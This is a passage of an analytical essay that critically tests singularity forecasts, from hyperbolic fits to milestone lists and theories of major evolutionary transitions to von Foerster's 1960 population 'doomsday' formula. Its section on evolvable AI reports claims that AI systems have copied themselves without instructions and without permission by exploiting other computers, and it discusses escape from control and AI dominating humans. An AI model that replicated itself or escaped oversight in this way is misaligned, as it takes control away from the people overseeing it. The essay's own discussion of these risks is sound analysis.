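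The R² of 0.999 makes the formula seem more precise than it is. It apparently refers to the logarithms of the rates, which span more than eight powers of ten, so even large errors hardly reduce it. The formula's estimates of the gaps between Modis's dates are typically off by about 20 percent, and the worst is off by about 50 percent. For example, it puts 1.07 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, but Modis's dates for them are 1.65 million years apart.

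### The singular date as a turning point

Korotayev doubts that a leap is coming because world population stopped following its own hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before the singular date. He expects milestones to follow a similar course and cites studies that find slower technological and economic growth in recent decades. He therefore thinks the singular date marks an inflection point, after which change continues but slows.

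This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't come from the formula, because a hyperbola has no inflection point. The lists also can't show whether a slowdown began around 1973, because the last gap in each runs from 1950 to the 1990s.

A slowdown could have benefits. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire thinks the trend is near its last step, and that a slower pace would relieve some of the stress of rapid change, such as outdated skills and products released without enough testing. Growth would also continue, since half of the growth on an S-curve comes after its midpoint. LePoire compares the trend with fundamental physics, where discoveries came slowly in the time of Galileo and Newton and fastest in the early to mid twentieth century. He also suggests that energy supplies may determine when the slowdown comes, so a civilization without oil might have slowed down at a lower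 level.

### The milestones due in the 2020s

Korotayev's formulas give the following gaps between milestones if we take them literally:

| Start of year | Gap from Modis's list | Gap from Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 2024 | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 2026 | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 2028 | 6 months | None, since the singular date has passed |

The formula for Modis's list puts the next milestones after the Internet (1995) in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and mid-2026, with two more by mid-2028.

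Smartphones, mRNA vaccines, chatbots and AI agents that write software could fill those places only on a generous count, because Modis treats electricity, radio, the car and the aeroplane as a single milestone. By that standard, chatbots and AI agents are one milestone at most, and smartphones probably belong with the Internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts only one new milestone since 1995, AI in 2023.

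By his count, the latest gap is 28 years, while the formula gives 17. This is a larger relative error than any in the data Korotayev fitted, so the hyperbola seems to no longer fit, as he expected. However, 28 years is still shorter than the previous gap of about 45, so the gaps between milestones are still shrinking, but by less than the formula implies.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to that time. His "complexity" is therefore the same quantity as Panov's and Korotayev's rate, and nobody has measured it separately.

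He argues that total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount added per milestone should follow a bell-shaped curve. In the 2025 article, he fits this curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. He plots the milestones by number rather than by year, and the curve peaks between number 13, the Internet, and number 14, AI.

The height of the curve also gives the date of the next milestone. In one version of the fit, the height at the AI milestone in 2023 is 0.0363, so the next milestone comes 1 / 0.0363, or about 27.5, years later, around 2050. Modis thinks it could combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects the three after that between 2085 and 2092, 2142 and 2163, and 2251 and 2310.

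Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, supports the bell shape with an analogy to cream in coffee. The cup is easy to describe while the cream lies on top and again when everything has mixed, but harder while the cream is swirling. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises throughout, and complexity is greatest when entropy rises fastest. Modis concedes that this relationship doesn't hold rigorously in every case. The analogy also can't show when complexity will peak, because a cup of coffee soon reaches equilibrium on its own, while the Sun will keep supplying the Earth with energy for billions of years. The claim that complexity is peaking now depends entirely on the fit.

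His forecasts have a mixed record. In 2002 he compared an exponential curve with an S-curve and preferred the S-curve. About twenty years later, in an update of the same article, Modis noted that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The S-curve put the next one around 2033. If we accept his later judgment that AI was a milestone in 2023, all three kinds of curve missed it:

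| Curve | First milestone after 1995 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Modis) | 2008 | 15 years too early |
| Hyperbolic (Korotayev's formula) | About 2012 | 11 years too early |
| S-curve (Modis) | About 2033 | 10 years too late |

The S-curve beat the hyperbola by only about a year. It did better on the number of milestones, since the exponential curve required three by 2018 and the hyperbola four by 2026. But Modis both made the forecast and judged what counts as a milestone.

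A milestone that arrives earlier than expected is evidence against a slowdown, because it shortens the gap since the previous one. Modis instead refitted his curve, which moved the peak in complexity's growth. In 2002 he wrote that complexity had already reached its fastest growth. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), he placed AI at the start of the slowdown and expected it to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet. By 2025 he expected AI to add slightly more than the Internet.

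None of Modis's data points lies beyond the peak. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap on the list is longer than the one before it. AI has no data point yet, because its value depends on when the next milestone comes. So he is estimating the peak from only the rising side of the curve, which is as unreliable as estimating the ceiling of an S-curve from early data. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that his data fit either the first half of an S-curve or a run-up to a singularity.

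The next milestone, which Modis forecasts for 2050, will be a better test. His forecast will have failed if self-improving AI, or anything else, produces a change as important as the Internet in the 2030s. It would help if he said now what he would count as such a change.

### Nazaretyan's fork

Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, took the singular date as a point where history could go in several directions. He placed it around the middle of this century and compared its importance to that of the origin of life. He called it a "polyfurcation" and described three outcomes:

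- Civilization collapses, and eventually life on Earth disappears.
- Civilization stabilizes at its present level, though he thought this could only delay a collapse.
- Civilization reaches a higher level of complexity.

Nazaretyan thought that earlier turning points could also have ended in stagnation or collapse, and he assumed that on most planets they did. People can only study the record of a planet that avoided both for long enough to produce people, so four billion years of success on Earth are weak evidence about how the next turning point will end.

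He thought the outcome would depend on what he called the techno-humanitarian balance. A society with more powerful technology needs stronger cultural restraints on aggression to survive. In his equation, internal stability rises with the quality of these restraints and falls with technological power. If stability were simply restraint divided by power, a society whose weapons became ten times as powerful while its restraints became only twice as strong would be a fifth as stable as before.

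According to Nazaretyan, this explains why violent death rates have fallen over thousands of years while weapons have improved. He counted about 500,000 violent deaths a year between 2000 and 2010, or roughly 7 per 100,000 people, which he considered a record low. He had once agreed with the astronomer Martin Rees that civilization had an even chance of surviving the century. By 2017 he thought that was too optimistic, because enthusiasm for "small victorious wars" had grown again since 2011.

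Unlike most forecasts of a metasystem transition, his account requires better control of human aggression before the jump, because civilization wouldn't otherwise survive to make it. But he had no independent measure of restraint, so if a society collapses, he can always conclude that its restraints were too weak for its technology. The three outcomes also cover almost everything that could happen, so the date is the most testable part of the forecast.

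Nazaretyan wrote that Graeme Snooks (an Australian economist), Panov and Kurzweil had all independently reached the same date, the middle of the century. Korotayev disputes this. He writes that Snooks and Kurzweil never calculated a singularity date from their milestones, and that Panov's calculation gave 2004.

### How authors choose milestones

As with Last's three transitions, milestones could seem closer together just because we know more about recent events. Modis raises this problem himself. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years. He replies that people are unlikely to forget the most important events. His fit also depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting.

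That is a fair answer about forgetting, but authors also decide where one milestone ends and the next begins. Modis's 2002 list puts the Cambrian explosion, the first trees, insects and reptiles into one milestone, although they span more than 200 million years. He divides the last 250 years into five milestones: the industrial revolution, modern physics, the transistor and DNA, the Internet, and now AI. A historian in the distant future might group all five as the start of industrial civilization, and most of the recent acceleration would then disappear.

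Dobrolyubov, in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*, objects that such lists arbitrarily combine things as different as the Cambrian explosion and the arrival of electricity. He says strict mathematics needs one quantity that keeps the same meaning throughout, such as the number of people. His own model covers only transformations of society and spaces them evenly, 1,893 years apart, so it contains no acceleration. It places what he calls the global singularity, the transition to a single world society, in AD 3930. Leonid Grinin and colleagues selected major transitions in technology and calculated a singularity date in the early twenty-second century.

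The dates vary with the list and the method:

| Author | Basis | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Human history, two calculations | 1921 or 2025 |
| Sergey Grinchenko, 2001 | Milestones of planetary evolution | 1981 |
| Panov | His own list | 2004 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis's list | 2029 |
| Grinin and colleagues | Transitions in technology | Early 22nd century |
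| Dobrolyubov | Transformations of society | 3930 |

Panov and Korotayev used the same list and got dates 23 years apart. Panov assumed that each phase of evolution was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67, while Korotayev fitted a curve to the rates.

### Why the line is almost straight

The nearly straight line on Kurzweil's chart is less surprising than it looks, because any list with some events at every scale, from billions of years ago to decades ago, will give something close to a straight line. The gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time from that milestone to the end of the list. A gap of 30 percent of that time and one of 90 percent differ by a factor of three, which is a small distance on a chart that runs from decades to ten billion years.

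Placing 27 dates at random along a logarithmic time scale from 10 billion years ago to recent decades would give an estimated average R² of around 0.97. Most of the fit therefore comes from the kind of chart and the range of dates.

The constant in Korotayev's formula also depends mostly on how many milestones are on the list. If the 27 dates were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from 10 billion years to 34 years before 2029, each would be about 2.1 times as far from 2029 as the next. The constant would then be about 1.9, close to the 2.054 he found.

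The real lists fit better than random dates, at 0.999, so their milestones are more evenly spaced than chance would make them. This could reflect a real regularity in evolution, but the methods used to compile the lists can also produce it. For example, in 2025 Modis collected 128 events, sorted them into time intervals that grow longer by a constant ratio further into the past, and merged each cluster of events into one milestone. This makes it hard for two milestones to fall close together on a logarithmic scale, which tends to space them evenly.

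### How independent the lists are

The best reply to these objections is that Modis and Panov reached nearly the same curve separately. Korotayev asked both men, and neither had known of the other's work. He also found that they shared no sources, since Modis relied on Western publications in English and Panov mostly on Russian ones. Only one milestone, the origin of life 4 billion years ago, has practically the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

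This is good evidence that neither author copied the other. It is weaker evidence of a law of evolution, because two different lists will each give a nearly straight line if they cover all scales of time. Both men also worked with the same general scientific knowledge and looked back from around 2000.

That shared viewpoint matters most for the singular date, which depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Whether the date is 2029 or 2129 makes a large difference for recent events but none for an event 2 billion years ago. With Korotayev's constant for Modis's list, the gap from 1900 to 1950 alone would put the date at 2003, and the gap from 1950 to 1995 alone would put it at 2042. Panov's last gap ends in 1991 with the collapse of the communist bloc, an event that isn't on Modis's list. If Panov had ended it with the Internet in 1995, that gap would imply a date about seven years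 later. Korotayev sees "a very high degree of coincidence" in how closely the dates agree.

Other apparent confirmations are not independent. Kurzweil's "Canonical Milestones" chart uses Modis's dates, so it can't confirm them. ChatGPT generated one of the four main sets of milestones in Modis's 2025 article, and Modis then checked and edited that set. ChatGPT's training text may well include Kurzweil's chart and Modis's earlier lists.

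Lists from other centuries would be a more useful check. If a scholar using the same rules in 1900 had got a singular date soon after 1900, the date would mainly reflect when the scholar was writing. A date near 2027 would make the case for a real pattern much stronger. Henry Adams's two calculations of 1909 gave one date soon after he wrote and one near 2027.

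## Do past evolutionary transitions support a forecast of another?

Metasystem transitions at least share a definition, unlike the events in lists of milestones, but that definition is too broad to establish the steady rate needed to forecast when the next one will occur. Turchin and Joslyn's definition covers the origin of many-celled life, an army of conscripts and the Fortran compiler. Every firm that appoints its first manager would add a transition, and so would many new programming languages. Including these gives thousands of transitions a year, while counting only the great steps of life gives fewer than ten in four billion years.

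### What makes a transition large

Turchin and Joslyn's definition of scale ranks transitions in the wrong order. Their text for Principia Cybernetica describes the major steps of evolution as transitions "of a large scale", which could exclude a compiler, but it defines scale as the number of systems united. By that measure, the army of 10,000 conscripts ranks above some simple many-celled algae, which unite only 8 or 16 cells. It also ranks above the complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend, because that cell began with only two partners, a host and the bacterium that became the mitochondrion.

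They could instead call a transition large if its consequences are large. This fits the examples much better, but people can judge consequences only afterwards. The first algal cells that failed to separate after dividing probably made little difference for a very long time. A forecaster who watches people and computers join together today can't tell from this definition whether the change resembles the origin of animals or the formation of another army.

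Turchin and Joslyn also claimed that their concept allows "a kind of objective quantitative measure of evolution". The obvious measure is the number of levels of control, but a system can have more levels without being more capable. A programmer can write an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, and have it run a second interpreter, which runs a third, and so on. A stack of a hundred interpreters has a hundred levels of control and can do nothing that one interpreter couldn't do much faster. Simply counting levels would still place it far above the human beings on Turchin's six-level ladder.

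### Biology's narrower class

In 1995 the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a narrower class, the major transitions in evolution. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined these transitions mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information. They added a second feature, which is that units that could reproduce independently before the transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole after it. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight cases, and the table shows whether each one has the second feature.

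| Before | After | Do formerly independent units now reproduce only as parts of a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Free replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA | DNA and protein | No |
| Simple cells (prokaryotes) | Complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | Yes |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | Partly, since a parent needs a partner |
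| Single-celled organisms | Many-celled organisms | Yes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies | Yes, in the most integrated colonies |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

The second feature excludes the army and the compiler. Soldiers can leave the army and have children outside it, and a computer's arithmetic unit doesn't reproduce at all.

It also excludes human societies, as critics soon pointed out. Szathmáry kept them in his 2015 revision, which has seven transitions, from the first protocells to human societies with language, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. Societies can be included because, as Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, "major transition" can mean the appearance of either a new kind of individual or a new system of inheritance.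 The two often coincide but don't have to. Language clearly gave people a new way to pass on information, but it doesn't follow that people became parts of a larger individual, which is the precedent a forecaster would need for a global brain.

Many biologists now reserve the term "major transition" for the formation of new kinds of individuals. According to Stuart West and colleagues (2015), independent units first form a cooperative group, which then becomes an integrated whole. They argued that this requires cooperation, division of labour, communication, mutual dependence and almost no conflict within the group. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses a similar standard and gives three canonical examples: the complex cell, multicellular organisms and eusocial colonies, such as those of honeybees, where most members leave reproduction to a queen.

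Conflict is a problem because a unit that exploits the others will usually leave more copies of itself. The biologist David Queller distinguished two kinds of transition that overcome this, fraternal and egalitarian, which roughly match the joining of like and unlike units that Sharov described. In a fraternal transition, the units are relatives. All the cells of an animal descend from one fertilized egg, so the animal's eggs or sperm pass on a liver cell's genes even though the liver cell leaves no descendants of its own. In an egalitarian transition, the partners share no recent ancestor, but neither can reproduce without the other any longer, so a partner that harms the other also harms its own reproduction.

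### Doubts that these events are one kind

Even the biologists' class may be too varied to support a forecast. Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson argued in *The Miscellaneous Transitions in Evolution* (2011) that the original list mixes several kinds of change. Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell (2016) objected that the list neglects changes in metabolism, such as the origin of the photosynthesis that put oxygen in the air. Large animals could hardly exist without that oxygen, but photosynthesis didn't unite anything under a new level.

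Other biologists have drawn up quite different lists. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the eight transitions with Nick Lane's ten great inventions, which include sight and warm blood, and Eugene Koonin's six transitions, which include viruses and the main groups of animals. Only the complex cell appears on all three lists. Some mismatch is natural because Lane was looking for inventions rather than new levels, but a forecaster who wants to estimate a rate still has to choose which list to use.

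A good theory of why transitions happen would make the choice less important. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* found no coherent theoretical account of the major transitions and proposed one that treats them like phase transitions in physics, such as the freezing of water. In this model, evolving systems must be robust enough against disturbance before they can cross to the higher level. Measuring how far humanity is from such a threshold would provide a basis for a forecast, but nobody has done this.

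The signs of a transition are also hard to separate from its causes. Griesemer and Shavit (2023) point out in *Scaffolding individuality* that new individuals, new units of selection, and inheritance at several levels all result from a single process, so a researcher who uses one of them to explain the others is arguing in a circle. They recommend starting with how members of a community interact, which can be observed beforehand.

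### Humanity and the conditions for a transition

Humans cooperate extensively. In *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), Peter Turchin, a complexity scientist and Valentin Turchin's son, notes that 99.9 percent of people live in large societies organized as states. He considers the growth of these societies over the past 10,000 years a major evolutionary transition, as momentous as the origin of multicellular life. In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2023), Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues note that people, like the cells of a body, communicate, divide labour and depend on each other's success.

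People divide work much more finely than ants do, and often with strangers. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* therefore compares human specialists with the unrelated partners that formed the first complex cells, rather than with insect workers, which are close relatives. But human specialization is mostly a matter of behaviour, and people can usually reverse it, whereas a muscle cell can't become an egg cell. Most people also don't leave reproduction to a few members of the group, as worker bees do.

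Mutual dependence has grown too. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) assessed the past 12,000 years by size, specialization and inseparability, meaning how badly the parts fare without the whole. Societies have become larger and more specialized, and few people today could feed and clothe themselves alone. Still, they depend on having some society rather than a particular one, because people can emigrate, whereas a kidney can't move to another body by itself.

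McShea raised a related objection in 2023, which Nejad Kourki (2025) summarizes in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*. People belong to groups that cut across each other, so the groups don't form the neat hierarchy that biological transitions produce. A person may have a family in two countries, an employer in a third and a religion with followers around the world, while a cell belongs to one organ of one body. McShea also expects parts to become simpler as the whole takes over their functions, and finds little evidence that this has happened to people.

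Humanity does much worse at limiting conflict. People in a large society are mostly unrelated, and each can have children whatever happens to the neighbours. Courts and police make cheating riskier, but they don't remove the reasons for it the way descent from a single egg cell does for the cells of a body.

The hardest condition to meet is that the whole must reproduce. A honeybee colony produces daughter colonies, which resemble it because they descend from its queen. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey grants that one society may expand and replace another, but compares this with grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. The expanding society spreads without producing offspring societies.

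Nejad Kourki considers this decisive. He builds on McShea's distinction between selection for surviving longer, for growing more, and for leaving more offspring. Only the third kind produces the complex adaptations of a fully integrated organism, because a successful design is copied with small changes and the best copies are copied again. If societies merely last or collapse, selection removes the bad ones but doesn't produce improved versions of the good ones.

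A defender of the human transition can reply that societies copy each other's laws, schools and armies, so improvements can accumulate without any society having offspring. That seems right, but then the law or the school reproduces, rather than the society. Davison and Michod (2023) similarly took groups of cultural traditions as their unit, and found many of the steps of a biological transition in the development of early stone tools. Nejad Kourki warns that relaxing the conditions like this could make the framework incoherent. Relaxing them would also bring back the problem with Turchin's definition, since a class that includes every copied institution is again too broad to count.

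A global brain may still be possible. A network doesn't need offspring to solve problems, and people could build a highly intelligent one that no biologist would call an individual. But forecasters who drop the biological conditions can no longer cite cells and beehives as precedents.

### Stalled, or carried forward by culture

The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns (2007) suggested that humans may be stalled part-way through a transition from individual to group. That describes the mixed results quite well, since people depend on their groups but still reproduce as individuals. However, "stalled" implies that the transition would otherwise continue, and such a species may just stay part-way. Some amoebae, for example, live as single cells and gather into a multicellular body only when food runs out. Their lineage has existed for hundreds of millions of years without becoming permanently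 multicellular.

In 2021, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood proposed that humans are going through a transition in both inheritance and individuality, with culture gradually replacing genes as the main source of adaptation and societies turning into "superorganisms". They developed the argument in *BioScience* in 2025. For example, poor eyesight or a narrow pelvis once reduced a person's chances of leaving descendants, but glasses and caesarean sections now solve these problems long before genes could change. Because these solutions depend on schools, hospitals and trade, adaptation increasingly happens at the level of the group.

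Waring and Wood's examples are good evidence for a change in inheritance, in which culture has taken over much of the role of genes. They are much weaker evidence for a change in individuality, in which people become parts of a superorganism, because needing a hospital doesn't make a person part of something that reproduces.

*Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the populations of independent political units have grown more than a millionfold in 12,000 years. In its model, more intensive farming supports a denser population, so each person deals with more people than anyone can know personally, and rules have to replace personal knowledge. The model predicts that territory grows with population to the power 5/6 and social complexity with population to the power 1/6, and data on hundreds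 of societies support both predictions.

In these results, complexity grows much more slowly than population. If one society has a million times as many people as another, its territory should be about 100,000 times as large but its institutions only 10 times as complex. If the formula holds beyond the data, a world state of 10 billion people would be about 1.4 times as complex as a country of 1.4 billion. The formula is also smooth, with no population size at which a society suddenly changes in kind. It describes the complexity of institutions rather than intelligence, so it can't rule out a jump in problem-solving, but it provides no evidence of one.

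Peter Turchin's explanation for the growth of societies poses another problem for a global transition. He argues that competition between societies, above all war, forced them to become larger and better organized. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, simulated this process in Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Their model explained 65 percent of the variation in where and when large societies arose. Without the spread of military technologies such as chariots and cavalry, it explained only 16 percent.

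A single world society would have no rivals, so competition couldn't select among world societies, though it might push a few large blocs to become more integrated. Carmel tentatively lists the global network as the latest of six transitions in human society, after settlements, small cities, city-states, kingdoms and empires (Last found only three transitions in human history). The network would be the only one of the six that competition with others of its kind could not have shaped. Heylighen's mechanism of shared media and falling friction might drive integration instead, but the history of states is not evidence for that mechanism.

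### A person and an AI as one individual

Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, thinks people are very unlikely to merge into something like a beehive, but he considers a union between a person and an AI system "imminently realizable". He reasons from experiments in which researchers force microbes to reproduce as groups.

In one experiment, 60 small communities each started with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the most yellow communities, meaning those closest to half red and half green, both types persisted. Selection among communities had overcome the green cells' advantage within each one, even though nothing in the bacteria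 had made each community a unit beforehand.

Rainey argues that a law could do the same for people and AI. His proposal has three conditions:

- The interaction between a person and their AI device affects how many children the person has.
- Children receive a device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it.
- Law or custom requires everyone to carry a device and pass on its contents.

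Each person and device would then form a pair that differs from other pairs, and children would inherit those differences, so natural selection could act on the pairs. Rainey expects people and devices to become more and more dependent on each other, until nobody needs the law any more. He regards this more as a danger than as something to hope for, because a state or religious group could alter what children inherit.

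Phones already influence whom people meet and what they believe, so the first condition is plausible. The case for the second is much weaker today, because a company that updates its AI model for all users at once removes many of the differences between one family's device and another's. Rainey notes that a person and their gut bacteria would evolve as a unit only if no bacteria arrived from elsewhere after birth, and an update similarly brings in changes from outside the family.

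The proposal would also take longer than "imminently" suggests. A government could pass the law in a year, but selection would then act over human generations. Thirty-five generations, the same number as the rounds in the bacterial experiment, would take roughly 900 years. By then, designers would have changed the devices far more than selection had.

Rainey has since developed the idea with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that they compare a possible union of people and AI with the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell, and calls the idea "still speculative". One weakness of the comparison is that the ancestor of the mitochondrion once lived and reproduced on its own, whereas AI systems began as tools that people make and copy.

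Even a successful merger between a human and an AI might not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts the framework but asks what more such a pair would need to count as one thinker. Solé, Seoane, Hochberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, use the word "humanbot" for pairs that are tightly coupled but still act as two distinct agents. Billions of such pairs would still be separate units, with no new level of control above humanity.

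### AI systems that evolve by themselves

Szathmáry has applied his theory to AI. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn of systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such evolution requires AI systems that copy themselves, pass on their traits and differ in ways that affect their success. Müller and colleagues distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems to copy, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems spread in an open environment because they are good at spreading.

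Such evolution could be much faster than biological evolution. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains in a statement that AI systems could inherit what earlier systems had learned and improve by design instead of relying on lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that they could borrow useful code from unrelated systems, as bacteria pick up antibiotic resistance from other species. Müller and colleagues therefore want people to keep complete, centralized control over the copying of AI systems.

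The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but argued that they had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have done so without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution has not yet produced this behavior. Software normally makes exact copies, and selection cannot act on a population of identical systems. To evolve, a lineage would have to keep changing and passing on its changes outside human control, which requires much more than a single escape.

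They also argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because breeders can only test how a system behaves. This is convincing, since a thousand tests will miss a fault that shows up once in 100,000 uses 99 percent of the time.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but object that regulators can't use it without measurable thresholds. Forecasters have the same problem, because they would need to know, for example, how many generations of copies a system has produced without human help and how faithfully its changes persist.

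Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might bring a new major transition in which it "will replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement isn't a transition in the strict sense, because it doesn't require a new level of organization. Mammals, for example, took over many of the dinosaurs' roles without one. Evolvable AI would fit the 1995 definition better, as a new way of storing and passing on information. It would be a new kind of individual only if AI systems that could once copy themselves separately lost the ability to do so except as parts of a larger whole. Evolvable AI also wouldn't have to be intelligent, since viruses evolve successfully without thinking.

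### Counting the past cases

The forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of class. The table assumes, only for illustration, that transitions occur at random at a constant average rate.

| What counts | Past cases | Average gap | Chance of at least one in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szathmáry's revised list | 7 in about 4 billion years | About 570 million years | 1 in 19 million |
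| Carmel's list without the global network | 5 in 12,000 years | 2,400 years | About 1 percent |
| Turchin and Joslyn's definition | Many every year | Under a year | Practically certain |

Assuming a constant rate biases the assessment against the forecast, because people can change their institutions and machines much faster than natural selection changes genes. But if the biological rate doesn't apply for this reason, the biological cases are no longer evidence about timing. That leaves human history, where the number of transitions is disputed and it's doubtful that any of them meets the strict conditions.

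Even if everyone agreed on a list of transitions, there would be so few that their rate would be uncertain. If a class has three known cases, random variation alone gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the true average number of cases in the same period. The gaps are also very uneven. Roughly two billion years separate the first life from the first complex cells, and more than a billion separate those cells from the first animals. The apparent acceleration depends on choosing animals to mark the start of many-celled life. Many-celled life began independently at least two dozen times, and some bacteria formed many-celled threads more than two billion years ago. Dating the transition by those bacteria may place it before the first complex cells.

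Failed transitions are mostly missing from the record, which makes success look more likely than it is. Suppose that 100 lineages reach the stage where members cooperate, specialize and depend on each other, and that 10 of them go on to become new individuals. A lineage at that stage then has a 10 percent chance of making the transition. But a biologist who studies only the 10 successes will find that every one passed through this stage, and might conclude that humanity is likely to make the transition too. Nobody knows the real figure, because groups that fell apart left few fossils and those that stayed half-way look like ordinary social species.

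Transitions don't have to begin with anything impressive, either. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* notes that ordinary pressures towards efficiency and stability can drive them. Chromosomes may have evolved because linked genes copy themselves at the same time and so compete less. They became very important later, when they made gene networks possible. Rapid growth in computing power is therefore a poor guide to whether a transition has begun.

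Past transitions also don't support expecting the new whole to be more intelligent than its parts. A mushroom or an oak contains billions of cells but has no brain. The slime mould *Physarum* is a single giant cell, yet it can find short paths through a maze and link scattered food sources efficiently, though Solé and colleagues point out that the maze helps by limiting where the cell can grow. They also map simple organisms, brains and machines by their complexity and find clusters separated by large empty regions, rather than a steady rise in intelligence from one level of organization to the next.

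A transition can still make intelligence possible later. Brains need many cells, so Turchin could fairly say that multicellular life made them possible. But multicellular algae existed about a billion years ago, several hundred million years before the first animal had a brain.

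## Do population and economic growth point to a date?

Biologists disagree about which transitions to count, but demographers can count people and economists can estimate output. Both grew faster and faster for long stretches of history, and several authors have fitted the data with curves that reach infinity this century. The best known of these dates, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

### The doomsday formula

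In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost a simple hyperbola. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was von Foerster's birthday.

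Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction. Like any hyperbolic trend, the population trend he extrapolated had to end before the date at which it would become infinite.

The reasoning behind it was about collective intelligence. Animals in a crowded environment mostly compete, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population is then a stronger player, so it grows faster. They tested only what this idea implies for population, not whether larger populations solve problems better.

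The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Mid-1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Mid-2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

For decades there were more people than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 piece in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it fell behind in about 1993.

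Other authors date the break much earlier. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, puts it in 1962–63, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts it in the late 1970s. The dates differ mainly because population and its growth rate left the curve at different times. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at just over 2 percent a year. The formula required 2 percent by 1977 and 4 percent by 2002, while the real rate was falling. But population was about 10 percent above the formula's figure, and that gap took until the 1990s to close. The forecast therefore still looked good some 25 years after the growth rate had turned, which makes the growth rate a better place than the total to look for a break in a trend.

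Von Foerster and his colleagues also wrote that keeping the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly below half that level. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

### More people, more inventions

The 1960 formula describes hyperbolic growth without explaining how larger numbers help. Korotayev proposed two equations that do:

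dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

T is the level of technology, bT is the number of people the Earth can support with it, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, population grows until it reaches the ceiling bT. In the second, the percentage growth rate of technology is cN. This rate rises with population because a larger population includes more potential inventors, and an invention takes no more work to create if more people use it.

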